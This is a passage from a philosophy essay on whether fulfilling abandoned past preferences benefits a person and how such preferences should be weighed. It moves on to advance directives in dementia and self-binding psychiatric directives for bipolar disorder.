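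Choo's own no-future time-of-desire view, published in 2025 in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, combines Dorsey's principle with Lin's. It implies that Helen benefits and Gary doesn't. Gary can't benefit at thirty, because he no longer wants to live in Japan, or at twenty-one, because he hasn't gone there yet. Helen benefits at fifty, because she has the desire then and the singing is already in the past. On this view, fulfilling a supplanted preference after the person has lost it never benefits them, even if the preference was unconditional.

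The result is attractive and, unlike the concurrence requirement, is supported by a reason. But the two principles show only that Gary doesn't benefit at twenty-one or at thirty. To conclude that he doesn't benefit at all, Choo has to rule out a benefit with no date. He argues that it would be odd for Helen's benefit to have a date and Gary's to have none, since Helen's and Gary's desires and the objects of those desires all occur at definite times. He also appeals to the intuition that living in Japan didn't benefit Gary. Someone who rejects that intuition can accept both principles and still think that Gary's life as a whole went slightly better because he got what he once wanted. The 2013 post allows for this view by questioning whether benefits need dates.

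### Replacing a desire and fulfilling the new one

Desire theorists also disagree about whether a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that they can fulfil. Some think we help people only by giving them what they already want. Others, including Heathwood, add up the satisfactions in a life, so a new and satisfied desire makes the life better. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World* describes Faith, who wants to be an astronaut. She could become one, or take a pill that makes her want to be a pilot and then become a pilot. If the rest of her welfare would be the same either way, the two lives have equal totals of satisfaction, and she seems to have as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. A theorist who measures her future by how strongly she desires it now will prefer the astronaut's life.

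The disagreement matters most before a person's desires change. If Faith already wants to be a pilot, theorists on both sides can agree that flying planes would be good for her. Those who count only existing desires can't defend her old ambition on that basis, because she no longer has it. Likewise, counting only existing desires may be a reason not to talk an eighteen-year-old out of medicine, but it is no reason to send a contented carpenter to medical school.

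What Faith loses by switching depends on when fulfilling a desire benefits a person. Under the concurrence requirement, her wish to go into space stops mattering when she swallows the pill. On the time-of-desire view, her desire to be an astronaut remains frustrated for all the years she had it, and a happy career as a pilot doesn't change that. A theorist who adds up the welfare in her whole life then has a reason to prefer that she go into space, even if he sees nothing wrong with creating new desires. He doesn't have that reason if he cares only about future benefits.

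## If old preferences count, how should they be weighed against present ones?

If fulfilling an old preference does a person any good, anyone acting for that person has to weigh it against what the person wants now. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, Tom has to decide whether his sister's old, strong wish to keep their parents' house matters more than her new, mild wish to sell it. Sen refuses to reduce utility to a single number, so on his view Tom could leave the two wishes unranked, but a utilitarian needs a total for each option.

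### Equal weight, no weight or a discount

Rønnow-Rasmussen counts two preferences as equals when only their strength determines which one to fulfil. He asks whether utilitarians should always, sometimes or never treat past and present preferences as equals. Those who answer "sometimes" or "never" can either exclude a past preference or give it less weight than its strength would suggest.

| Are past preferences equal to present ones? | Weight of a past preference, if a present one has weight 1 |
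|---|---|
| Never, and we exclude them | 0 |
| Never, and we discount them | Between 0 and 1 |
| Always | 1 |
| Sometimes, and we exclude the rest | 1 for some, 0 for others |
| Sometimes, and we discount the rest | 1 for some, between 0 and 1 for others |

A single formula covers all five positions. Let s(t, x) be the strength of the person's preference for option x at time t, and let w(t) be the weight we give to preferences from that time. The value of x is then

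V(x) = Σ w(t) · s(t, x)

where we add up all the times at which the person has a preference about the matter.

Suppose the sister's old preference for keeping the house had a strength of 9 and her present preference for selling it has a strength of 4. Assume for now that each preference counts once. If present preferences have a weight of 1, selling scores 4 and keeping scores 9 times the weight of past preferences. Keeping therefore wins only if that weight is above 4/9, or about 0.44. For example, selling wins by 4 to 2.7 at a weight of 0.3, and keeping wins by 4.5 to 4 at a weight of 0.5.

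If old and present preferences have equal weight, Tom should keep the house. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counter-intuitive because the sister would feel frustrated now for the sake of a wish she no longer has. He is less sure about cases where the present preference is about something the person won't experience. If the sister lived abroad and would never learn what happened to the house, neither choice would disappoint her. So part of our reluctance to overrule her may be concern for her feelings rather than a belief that old preferences don't count.

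His other example, which doesn't involve frustration, is a choice between an inhabited world and an empty one containing what the dead once wanted. Equal weighting could favour the empty world, and discounting past preferences makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If past preferences have a weight of 0.1, the empty world is still favoured when their total strength is more than ten times that of the living people's preferences. Only a weight of zero, or some limit on how much past preferences can contribute in total, avoids this result.

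### Why a discount is hard to justify

Discounting old preferences seems a natural compromise for someone who thinks they matter a little. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that we need an account of what makes fulfilling a preference valuable, and that the two obvious accounts don't support a discount.

On the first account, only the pleasure of experiencing the fulfilment has value. The sister would get no such pleasure from Tom's keeping the house, so her old preference counts for nothing. But, like Brandt's happiness theory, it also ignores present wishes whose fulfilment the person never experiences. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks the account is unstable. If pleasure is what matters, it is hard to see why only the pleasure of getting what we want should count, and a theorist who counts other pleasures no longer treats preferences as the source of value.

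On the second account, the fulfilment itself has value, whether or not anyone experiences it. An old preference can be fulfilled just as a present one can, so its weight should be 1. To defend a weight of 0.3, a theorist would have to explain why the passing of time takes away 70 per cent of the value. Rønnow-Rasmussen allows that teaching people to give some weight to past preferences might be useful. That would be a reason to teach it, but it wouldn't show that fulfilling those preferences is valuable in itself.

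He sees one way out, which is to stop treating the fulfilment of different preferences as the same kind of value. We could then judge each case separately and might find that being past disqualifies a preference in some cases but not in others. He thinks utilitarians can't accept this, since they need a common value to maximise.

This is a good argument against choosing a discount simply because it gives comfortable answers. But someone can reach an intermediate figure without believing that fulfilment loses value over time. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that past preferences count fully and a 70 per cent chance that they don't count at all. The expected value of keeping the house is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, while selling is worth 4 either way. He should sell, just as he would with a discounted weight of 0.3. Here the 0.3 is the probability he gives to past preferences counting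 fully, so he doesn't need a theory on which they are worth 30 per cent.

### How long the preference lasted

So far the calculation has ignored how long a preference lasts. In *Då-För-Nu Preferenser och Preferensutilitarism*, a Swedish version of his paper, Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) concedes that strictly speaking duration should count too, but for simplicity he considers only strength. Including duration makes a large difference.

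Suppose the sister opposed a sale for twenty years and has favoured one for a year. If we count each year once, keeping the house scores 180 times the weight given to her past preferences, and selling still scores 4. Keeping it wins if that weight is above 1/45, or about 0.02. If we also expect her to favour selling for another thirty years, selling scores 124, and keeping the house wins only if the weight is above about 0.69. So the same weight can give opposite answers depending on whether Tom counts her future preferences.

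Discounting older preferences more heavily doesn't help much if the future is left out. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the twenty past years have a combined weight of almost exactly 1, which again gives 9 for keeping and 4 for selling. For selling to win, each year would have to count for less than about 31 per cent of the next. With a discount that steep, what she wanted three years ago would count for about 3 per cent of what she wants now.

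In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a desire should count in proportion to how long a person holds it. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each live for two hours. Alice always wants a certain wall to be yellow. For his first hour Bob wants it to be blue, and for his second he wants it to be green. The three desires are equally strong, and someone will paint the wall after both people are dead. If duration didn't matter, the three colours would be equally good. But yellow would give Alice what she wanted all her life, while blue or green would give Bob what he wanted for only half of his. Treating those results as equally good would give Bob an advantage just because he changed his mind. Bostrom therefore counts minutes of desire, which gives yellow 120 and blue and green 60 each.

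Counting minutes also avoids the problem of how to count desires. If Bob's favourite colour had drifted gradually from blue to green, he would have had indefinitely many slightly different desires. If each one counted separately, together they would outweigh the desires of a thousand people like Alice. The same problem arises for anyone whose tastes change gradually, since there may be no fact about how many preferences they have given up.

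The proportional rule has an uncomfortable result for Simbad, a sailor who has always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, he decides he would rather lie in the churchyard beside his wife. Bostrom suggests several reasons to follow the later wish. Simbad may have always wanted a fitting end and only lately realised what that would be, or his later wish may be better informed. But if no such explanation applies, Bostrom accepts that someone who aims only to satisfy desires should bury Simbad at sea. Bostrom thinks this seems wrong because real cases almost never lack such explanations.

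The result also depends on which hours we count. Bostrom argues that dreamless sleep shouldn't add to a desire's weight, since otherwise someone who wanted to be king could strengthen their claim by sleeping for thousands of years. He is less sure about hours when a person is awake but not thinking about the desire. Ignoring those hours could reverse the result in Tom's case. Suppose his sister thought about the house for only an hour a year while she opposed the sale, but has spent sixty hours on it since changing her mind. Keeping the house then scores 20 × 9, or 180, and selling it scores 60 × 4, or 240, so selling wins even if past and present count equally. Counting only these hours answers Brandt's complaint about giving weight to forgotten wishes. However, it makes the value of keeping the house depend on how much she worried about it, and people often worry least about things they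 take for granted.

### Should it matter that a preference is past?

Temporal neutrality is the principle that the time at which a person holds a desire doesn't in itself affect how much the desire counts. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, suggests a similar ideal by describing a most prudent life as one in which a person always acted to coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires as well as possible. Most people find the principle easier to accept for the future than for the past. In *Prudence and past selves* (2017), Dorsey calls it a platitude that we shouldn't refuse a small sacrifice now for a larger benefit later. He thinks it is less clear what prudence requires towards our past selves, and argues that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate past benefits.

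Bostrom uses special relativity to argue for neutrality, the view that a desire's ethical weight can't depend on whether it is past. Under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. If only a person's most recent desire counted, someone with a fast enough spaceship could escape an obligation by changing speed, because that would change which of a distant person's desires was the most recent.

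The argument is weaker than it looks, because all observers agree on the order of events in a single person's life. They agree that Simbad wanted the churchyard after he wanted the sea. They also agree on what the climber wanted when he was on Everest, because he was there. The argument does create a difficulty for rules, such as the concurrence requirement, that compare a person's desires with what is happening far away at the same moment. But most disputes about old preferences don't involve such distances, and a theorist could restrict the rule to exclude cases that do.

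Hare and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz debated past preferences in the journal *Theoria* in 1989. Rabinowicz criticised Hare's account in "Hare on Prudence", and Hare replied in "Prudence and Past Preferences". One of Hare's examples was someone who had wanted to be a train driver as a young boy.

The dispute matters for Hare because of how he argued for utilitarianism. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains the method with a lecturer who would rather cycle to work than drive, although two students are waiting for him. His preference for cycling has strength 4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths 3 and 2. Hare thought that if the lecturer fully imagined being each student, he would come to want the same thing, just as strongly, for the case in which he was in that student's position. The conflict would then be among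 his own preferences, and he could settle it by weighing them against each other. Since 3 and 2 together outweigh 4, he should drive.

If imagination can give the lecturer his students' preferences, it seems it should also give him those of the boy he once was. Hare could avoid this conclusion by considering which time each preference is about. In his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, he had said that prudence aims to satisfy what we want at each time for that same time. This includes the boy's wish for a toy train on his seventh birthday but excludes his wish to drive trains as a man. The rule is neutral between past and future, because it also excludes what a man of forty wants for his old age.

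Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks Hare's reply overlooks the drawback of counting only pleasurable fulfilment. He also reports another suggestion Rabinowicz made in 1989, that utilitarian concern for others is perhaps an extension of our concern for ourselves. On this view, if we naturally care about our own future and not our past, utilitarians should be forward-looking as well. Rabinowicz admitted that this leaves open the tricky question of why we shouldn't identify with people in the past. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that the psychology is settled, or that it would tell us what to value. His second doubt seems right, since people also naturally care more about next week than next year, and few philosophers think this shows that next year matters less.

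Hare's principle of imaginative identification has a limit that may be more useful here. Rabinowicz points out that if I imagine being a sadist, I don't come to want to cause pain in that situation, because I think the sadist's preference is corrupt. Similarly, the sister might look back on her opposition to the sale as a refusal to accept her parents' deaths. She would then have a reason to give it no weight that doesn't depend on its being past. But she doesn't have this reason if she still thinks her old preference was a good one and has only lost interest.

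### Comparing lives by how it feels to lead them

Sometimes a person's choice determines how their preferences will change. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another person knows she will wish she were single if she marries, and married if she stays single. Neither can simply go by the preferences they will end up with, because they would have to know what they will choose before they could work out which choice is best.

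Bykvist proposes comparing how much the person would favour each life while leading it. The table uses his figures for someone choosing between two lives.

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer life 1 whichever life she led. But she would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it (0) and glad of life 2 while leading it (6). Bykvist compares these two attitudes and concludes that life 2 is better for her. He therefore rejects the principle that one life must be better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led.

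Bykvist also rejects adding up all the attitudes a person would have to each life. Suppose someone would hate both lives at −20 while leading the first, and love both at 20 while leading the second. Each life's total is zero, but she would clearly be better off in the second. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie suggested subtracting something for regret, for example when a person has a satisfying career but is sorry never to have written a certain book. Bykvist replies that if the regret bothers her, it already affects how she feels about her life as a whole, so subtracting for it would count it twice.

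Bykvist (2006) says in *Prudence for changing selves* that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do. This rules out one argument for sending the carpenter to medical school, that a version of them who became a doctor would have been horrified by carpentry. The ambition they really had at eighteen could still count, because those years belong to the carpenter's life too. Bykvist's 2007 model avoids this problem by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. In a footnote, he says that in a more realistic model a life could be good even if the person didn't always favour it, provided that the periods when they did made up for the rest. Taken by itself, that remark lets an eighteen-year-old's dislike of carpentry count against the carpenter's life.

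Bykvist argued in 2003 that when people change their minds during their lives, preference theorists can avoid having to satisfy outdated desires without excluding them just for being past. The rule that Moreno calls diagonalism shows how. It counts only what a person wants in each period for that same period. This excludes both past preferences about the present and present preferences about the future, because each is about a period other than the one in which the person holds it.

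The rule explains Tom's case well. For twenty years the sister wanted the house to stay in the family, and each year it did. If each year's preference was about that year, it was fulfilled at the time, and selling the house now doesn't change that. Only her present preference remains to be fulfilled, so Tom should sell. But the explanation fails if at thirty she wanted the house to stay in the family forever. The rule then leaves out part of what she wanted, just as it leaves out a young person's hope of not ending up in a quiet suburb.

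Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, explains why that loss can matter. People care about which preferences they have, as well as about satisfying them. Someone committed to ending world poverty, for example, also wants to keep caring about it. Voorhoeve describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a contented banker. As an artist, Paul rates his present life at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the banker's life, with the banker's tastes, at 0.3. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

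Under Bykvist's method, we compare the 0.8 with the 1, so banking is better if the two scales are comparable. Voorhoeve thinks this neglects Paul's interest in shaping the person he becomes. But judging the banker's life by the artist's standards would ignore what the banker thinks of it, perhaps for forty years. Voorhoeve finds serious drawbacks either way and suggests replacing preference satisfaction with a list of goods that people with different values can recognise.

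His objection is strongest before Paul changes. Once Paul is a banker with no wish to return to art, he can no longer protect his old preferences, and only an old wish about what sort of person he should be remains. We may admire the artist's loyalty to his values and regret that it failed, but it doesn't follow that making the banker poor and putting him back in a studio would do him any good.

### Averaging past, present and future selves

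In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person should decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a committee decides on behalf of its members. The value of each possible outcome is a weighted average of the values those selves give it. The person then uses these averages as the utilities in ordinary decision theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability.

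One of his examples is Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band. She has completely abandoned that ambition and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, she gets an invitation to join a band and an offer from a university. Suppose her past self values the band at 9 and physics at 1, while her present and future selves value the band at 0 and physics at 8. If the past self has a share p of the total weight, the band scores 9p and physics scores p + 8(1 − p). The band scores higher only if p is more than half. With a share of 0.2, physics scores 6.6 and the band 1.8.

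Pettigrew draws on Parfit's work on personal identity to argue that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to one's own now. This would reduce the influence of an old self whose values have disappeared. But if someone gives up a single strong ambition and otherwise hardly changes, her old self would still get a lot of weight because it is so similar to her present one, even though she no longer has that ambition.

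Pettigrew has a separate reason for giving weight to the past. In *Choosing for changing selves*, a Cardiff University blog post on his book, he explains that we must give some weight to future selves because our decisions affect them, but to past selves only if we owe them gratitude for sacrifices they made. Suppose Blandine worked every weekend as a teenager to pay for a music course, and those savings will now support her through a physics degree. On Pettigrew's account, she owes her teenage self something. If she had only daydreamed about being in a band, she would owe that self nothing, however strong or lasting the daydream was.

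This gives a reason for unequal weights that doesn't rely on the mere passing of time. But it doesn't fully answer Rønnow-Rasmussen, because gratitude is a reason to do something for a past self and doesn't explain why fulfilling her wish would be valuable in itself. Pettigrew doesn't need that explanation, since he is asking how a person should choose, but a desire theorist who wants to know whether the band would make Blandine's life go better still does.

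The average also requires a common scale for different selves. One method that Pettigrew considers, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. For Tom's sister, this would erase the difference between her strong old preference and her weak new one. Keeping the house would get 1 from her past self and selling 1 from her present self, so keeping would win only if the past weight were above 1, instead of above 4/9. Methods that preserve differences in strength need some other fixed point, such as an experience that both selves value equally, which may be hard to find after a large change in values.

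The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that we often can't know how we will value an experience until we have had it. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may be unable to say what utilities their future self would assign. Sarah Moss raises a related objection about how little we know in such cases. Both objections are more serious for future preferences than for past ones. Blandine knows what it was like to want to be a musician, though she may not remember accurately how much she wanted it.

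Another problem with weighting preferences by their closeness to a person's present outlook is that the weights shift as the person changes. She might pay a deposit today for something she expects to value less later, and then pay again to cancel it. Pettigrew discusses a version of this objection that Ahmed raised against Parfit, and replies that being open to such losses doesn't make a person irrational. The reply is plausible when someone's values have really changed, since we don't usually think a person is irrational for paying to leave a career they no longer believe in.

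Pettigrew's view may also give less definite advice than some readers want. He says that our duties to our other selves don't fix exact weights, so people can rationally use different ones. Suppose the sister owned the house herself and could reasonably give her past self anywhere between a fifth and three-fifths of the weight of her present self. That range includes weights on both sides of 4/9, so she could rationally keep the house or sell it. If she counted all twenty years of her opposition and only the one year since, keeping the house would win at every weight in the range, and she could not rationally sell it.

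## Can an earlier wish bind even if it adds nothing to welfare?

Pettigrew's duty of gratitude is a reason to honour an old wish whether or not doing so improves anyone's life. Brandt gives another reason, which is that following wills gives living people control over their estates. He similarly suggested that, morally, people perhaps ought to pay some attention to what the dead wanted, because it is good for the living to know that others will carry out their wishes.

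This reason supports a general practice, so it is weak when nobody would notice a breach. If a son is the only person who knows that his mother wanted her letters burned, keeping them won't shake anyone's confidence in wills. The reason also doesn't support following supplanted preferences. People can change their wills until they die, and executors follow the last valid version. Holding people to wills they had torn up would defeat the purpose of the practice, which is to give them control over their property. The harder cases involve someone who is still alive and now wants something else, but can no longer reconsider the decision as carefully as they made it.

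### Advance directives and dementia

An advance directive is a document in which a person states how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach, under which whoever decides for the patient should follow a directive if there is one. Otherwise they should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and rely on the patient's general interests only if they know too little to do that. Lawyers developed this approach for conditions such as a persistent vegetative state, in which patients have no present wishes that could conflict with their old ones, but people with dementia often do have such wishes.

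The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik used to visit. She read a mystery novel in what seemed to be random order and couldn't remember names, but Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment. He thought her earlier decision should prevail.

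One of Dworkin's arguments is about Margo's own good. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a novel, from critical interests, which are met when the things a person values become a reality. A sailor who cares about a wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought Margo likewise keeps her critical interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia, although she can no longer understand it. Anyone who denies that old preferences add to welfare will reject this argument, since it implies that Margo benefits from getting something she has stopped caring about.

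His other argument doesn't depend on any benefit to her. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asked why we let competent adults make choices that are bad for them. He concluded that autonomy matters because it makes people responsible for shaping their lives according to their own values. A common answer, that people usually know their own interests best, doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they agree that they would be better off not smoking, or let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. Someone who decides how doctors should treat her in dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have led. In Sen's terms, following her decision respects her as an agent, even if it does nothing for her well-being. Dworkin called the right to control one's later treatment "precedent autonomy".

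Dworkin considered the objection that autonomy is only a right to have one's present decisions respected. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, tells his doctors in writing never to give him one, even if he begs. After an accident he needs blood, and he begs for it. Dworkin thought that if the man's mind is clear, the doctors should agree, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day. But if the accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers, giving him blood would violate his autonomy. In both cases he wants the blood now and will regret it later, so Dworkin inferred that a person must be competent to countermand an earlier decision.

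This reasoning applies less clearly to permanent dementia. The doctors should treat the clear-headed man even if they expect him to regret it, so expected regret alone doesn't justify refusing the transfusion. But regret may still matter when the patient is incompetent. We may want to withhold blood from the deranged man partly because, if he survives, he will have to live with something he considers worse than death, whereas Margo, if she survives, will go on enjoying her book. Dworkin said that the expected regret matters only because it confirms that the man hadn't changed his mind while competent, but the two transfusion examples don't establish that.

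Dworkin accepted that his view could mean letting a patient die who pleads to live. He allowed that we might be unable to let the patient die, or might have other good reasons to give the treatment, but he insisted that giving it would violate the patient's autonomy. So one can believe in precedent autonomy and still think compassion is sometimes a good enough reason to override it.

He also limited the right in ways that exclude most old preferences. There must be evidence that the person actually made a decision with the present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough that a patient was always vigorous and would probably have hated being dependent, because autonomy lets people, not their relatives, shape their lives. The great majority of people with dementia have made no such decision. A decision also loses its authority if the person changes their mind while still competent. The user who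 gave up medicine for carpentry at twenty-two did that, so precedent autonomy gives the old ambition no authority.

### The patient as she is now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so whoever acts for a patient should do what is best for her from now on. Her unfulfilled earlier hopes may be unfortunate, but nobody can put that right. This argument fails as a general principle because, as Brandt noticed, we can still bring about things people used to want, even though we can't add to their past pleasures. Dresser's objection is stronger if fulfilling an abandoned wish does the patient no good. Margo's enjoyment of her life then conflicts only with the authority of her earlier decision, and it is hard to see why that authority should always prevail. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that doctors should sometimes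 disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. This is compatible with following a directive once a patient is permanently unconscious.

Dresser also questioned whether the person who signed the directive still exists. If dementia has destroyed most of Margo's memories and character, she might be a new person, and the directive would be one person's order about another person's life. Dworkin believed that people survive even severe dementia, and admitted that if they didn't, he would have to give up many of his conclusions. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought a directive might have authority even if its author no longer existed. They suggested that if the patient is no longer a person, the author has something like a property right over the patient, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. This is a strange right to claim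 over someone who is conscious and can be happy. These doubts about identity hardly arise for ordinary changes of mind, after which people keep most of their memories and character.

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's description of the patients. Dworkin thought they had lost the ability to act from conviction or a sense of self. Jaworska separates having convictions from being able to act on them, and argues that a person can value something without having any conception of her life as a whole. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family, or believe that helping others is good, but be too forgetful to work out what to do about it. Suppose she once refused life-prolonging treatment because she valued independence above everything. She has since lost that commitment, but her attachment to her family gives her a strong interest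 in living. On Jaworska's view, her present values have authority, and the people who decide for her should help her act on them.

Valuing something is more than wanting it. In an example Jaworska discusses, a person with dementia longs for a new truck but doesn't realise that buying it would threaten their grandchildren's financial security, which the person also values. Refusing to buy the truck could then respect the person's present values. So Jaworska's argument doesn't imply that a present wish always overrides an earlier one.

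Jaworska and Dworkin both think that patients above some threshold of ability can overrule their earlier wishes, but they disagree about where that threshold lies. It isn't obvious whether Margo meets Jaworska's threshold, since a person can enjoy a novel without thinking that reading it is worthwhile. But Jaworska doesn't think the directive should automatically be followed if the patient has lost the ability to value things. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she argues that such a patient's interest in survival can outweigh even a serious earlier wish to avoid dementia. She says a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life.

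Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower still. She thinks we should protect a patient's ability to control her experiences through her own choices, even if those choices don't express any deeper values. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives patients. Someone who agrees with Dworkin can answer that living by one's convictions matters much more than getting one's way from day to day. This answer is plausible when the patient is choosing clothes or meals, but less plausible when she is asking to be kept alive.

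Legal systems generally stop short of Dworkin's conclusion. In 2025, Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues reviewed the law in eleven jurisdictions in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*. They report that ordinary advance directives are not designed to override the preferences of people who can still indicate their wishes to some extent. According to *New VSED Advance Directive*, every American jurisdiction that allows medical aid in dying requires patients to request it at the time and to have the capacity to decide then, so they cannot request it in advance in case they develop dementia. Quebec, however, has recently authorised advance requests for euthanasia.

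### Asking others to ignore a change of mind

In her imagined directive, Margo states what should happen if she develops dementia. Someone who gives a self-binding instruction goes further. They expect to change their mind, and they ask others to overrule the change. The usual example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas.

Suppose a man gives a friend his car keys before a party and tells her not to return them that night, whatever he says. At midnight he is drunk and demands the keys. She should keep them. Now suppose he instead asks her to hold the keys for a month because he wants to drive less. After two weeks he asks for them back, explaining, sober, that he has taken a job on the other side of town. She should return them. He foresaw in both cases that he would ask for the keys, but at midnight his judgment has lapsed,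 whereas after two weeks he has changed his mind.

So foreseeing a change doesn't show that it will be a lapse. The woman who vowed at twenty to give a tenth of her income to famine relief expected to become less generous. If at fifty she wants to stop, she may have grown selfish as she feared, or she may have thought hard about it and decided to support a disabled brother instead. Her vow covers both cases, but we can't treat her new wish as a lapse just because her younger self would have disapproved. Otherwise any teenager could dismiss in advance whatever they came to believe in middle age.

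The evidence of a lapse is stronger if the new wish was caused by something unrelated to reasons, such as drink or mania, and if the person rejects it afterwards as well as beforehand. The driver is glad the next morning that his friend kept the keys. Later approval isn't conclusive, though, because people can come to approve of almost anything others make them do. If parents forced the carpenter to go through medical school, the carpenter might well thank them later, but that wouldn't show that the refusal had been a lapse.

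We also need to know who can release others from the instruction. If I promise you money, you can release me from the promise but I can't release myself. The friend is keeping the keys for the driver's sake, so the driver seems to be the one who can release her, provided he is in a fit state to do so at midnight.

Dworkin's test of competence favours the person's present wishes. He thought people who give in to temptation can still exercise autonomy, so long as they have the general ability to live by their convictions. The clear-headed Witness can therefore release his doctors from his earlier wish, even though he is being weak by his own standards. By the same test, the dying sceptic who asks for a priest should have one if he is competent, even if he is afraid.

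Many supporters of self-binding would hold even competent people to their earlier wishes. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* explains that such contracts are usually meant to apply even when the patient is most likely legally competent, for example when an addict wants to give in to a craving. Supporters argue that waiting until someone is clearly incompetent may mean waiting until the damage is done. But it matters what enforcement involves. If a friend has asked you not to buy him cigarettes, you can refuse to buy them without forcing him to do anything. Injecting him with a drug while he objects is far more serious. A competent person's present refusal might therefore be enough to rule out force, even if his present request doesn't oblige anyone to help him break his resolution.

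### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatrists and lawyers have worked out self-binding in most detail for people with bipolar disorder, whose episodes of mania or severe depression alternate with periods of good health. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, observe that someone who knows mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may find it most rational to let trusted people enforce treatment. Gloeckler and colleagues give the example of a man who does well on lithium but tends to refuse all medication when manic. He may want to consent in advance to doctors admitting him to hospital before he becomes dangerous, because he expects to object at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a self-binding directive, unlike an ordinary psychiatric directive, can't be revoked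 in the circumstances it was written for.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what patients think of the idea. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether it was a good idea for people to be able to state that they want their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, and 90 (10 per cent) said definitely or probably no.

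The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking, and several described becoming a different person. About 36 per cent of the supporters had been detained under mental health law at least once, compared with 25 per cent of the 65 opponents, so the support doesn't come mainly from people who have never experienced compulsion. Of the opponents, 26 (40 per cent) thought that their wishes during an episode were valid. One said they enjoyed being manic and used those periods to move their life on in important ways. Mania isn't clearly a lapse for that person, since they also value what they do in it when they are well. About half of the opponents raised practical problems, such as a plan going out of date because its author changed their mind and forgot to revise it.

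The survey is good evidence that many patients want this option, but it probably overstates how many. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, a figure that includes carers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The question opened with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It also didn't mention forced treatment, and a care plan might equally ask for treatment at home. Even unanimous support wouldn't settle whether the wishes people have during an episode deserve respect, because it would mostly show what people think of those wishes when they aren't having an episode.

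Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reported that an international team reviewed the arguments on both sides, interviewed patients, relatives and professionals, and concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

Few legal systems allow patients to bind themselves. In the comparison by Gloeckler and colleagues, the Netherlands and the American state of Washington have laws that hold patients to their own advance consent. German law binds clinicians to a patient's directive. In the Australian state of Victoria, psychiatric directives only guide treatment. In England, Wales, Switzerland and Virginia, doctors can override directives to give emergency treatment to patients in involuntary care.

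The Dutch experience suggests that legally permitting self-binding directives isn't enough to get them used. The Netherlands has regulated them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few people complete them and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. A new law on compulsory care took effect in 2020. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) explains that the law lists restoring patients' autonomy among the purposes of such care, but that getting legal authorisation to act on a directive is still slow and complicated. Under this law, doctors must respect a competent patient's present refusal unless the patient's life is in danger or the patient poses a serious risk to others.

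### Competence, foresight and other people

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about patients who have lost the ability to make their own decisions, but none of their arguments gives an old instruction authority over a competent adult who has changed their mind. Even if the carpenter had begged their parents at eighteen to make them finish medical school, the parents would have no right to insist four years later. Only someone who defends contracts that bind people even when they competently refuse could disagree, and such contracts are usually meant for cravings and the onset of mania, not for a considered change of career.

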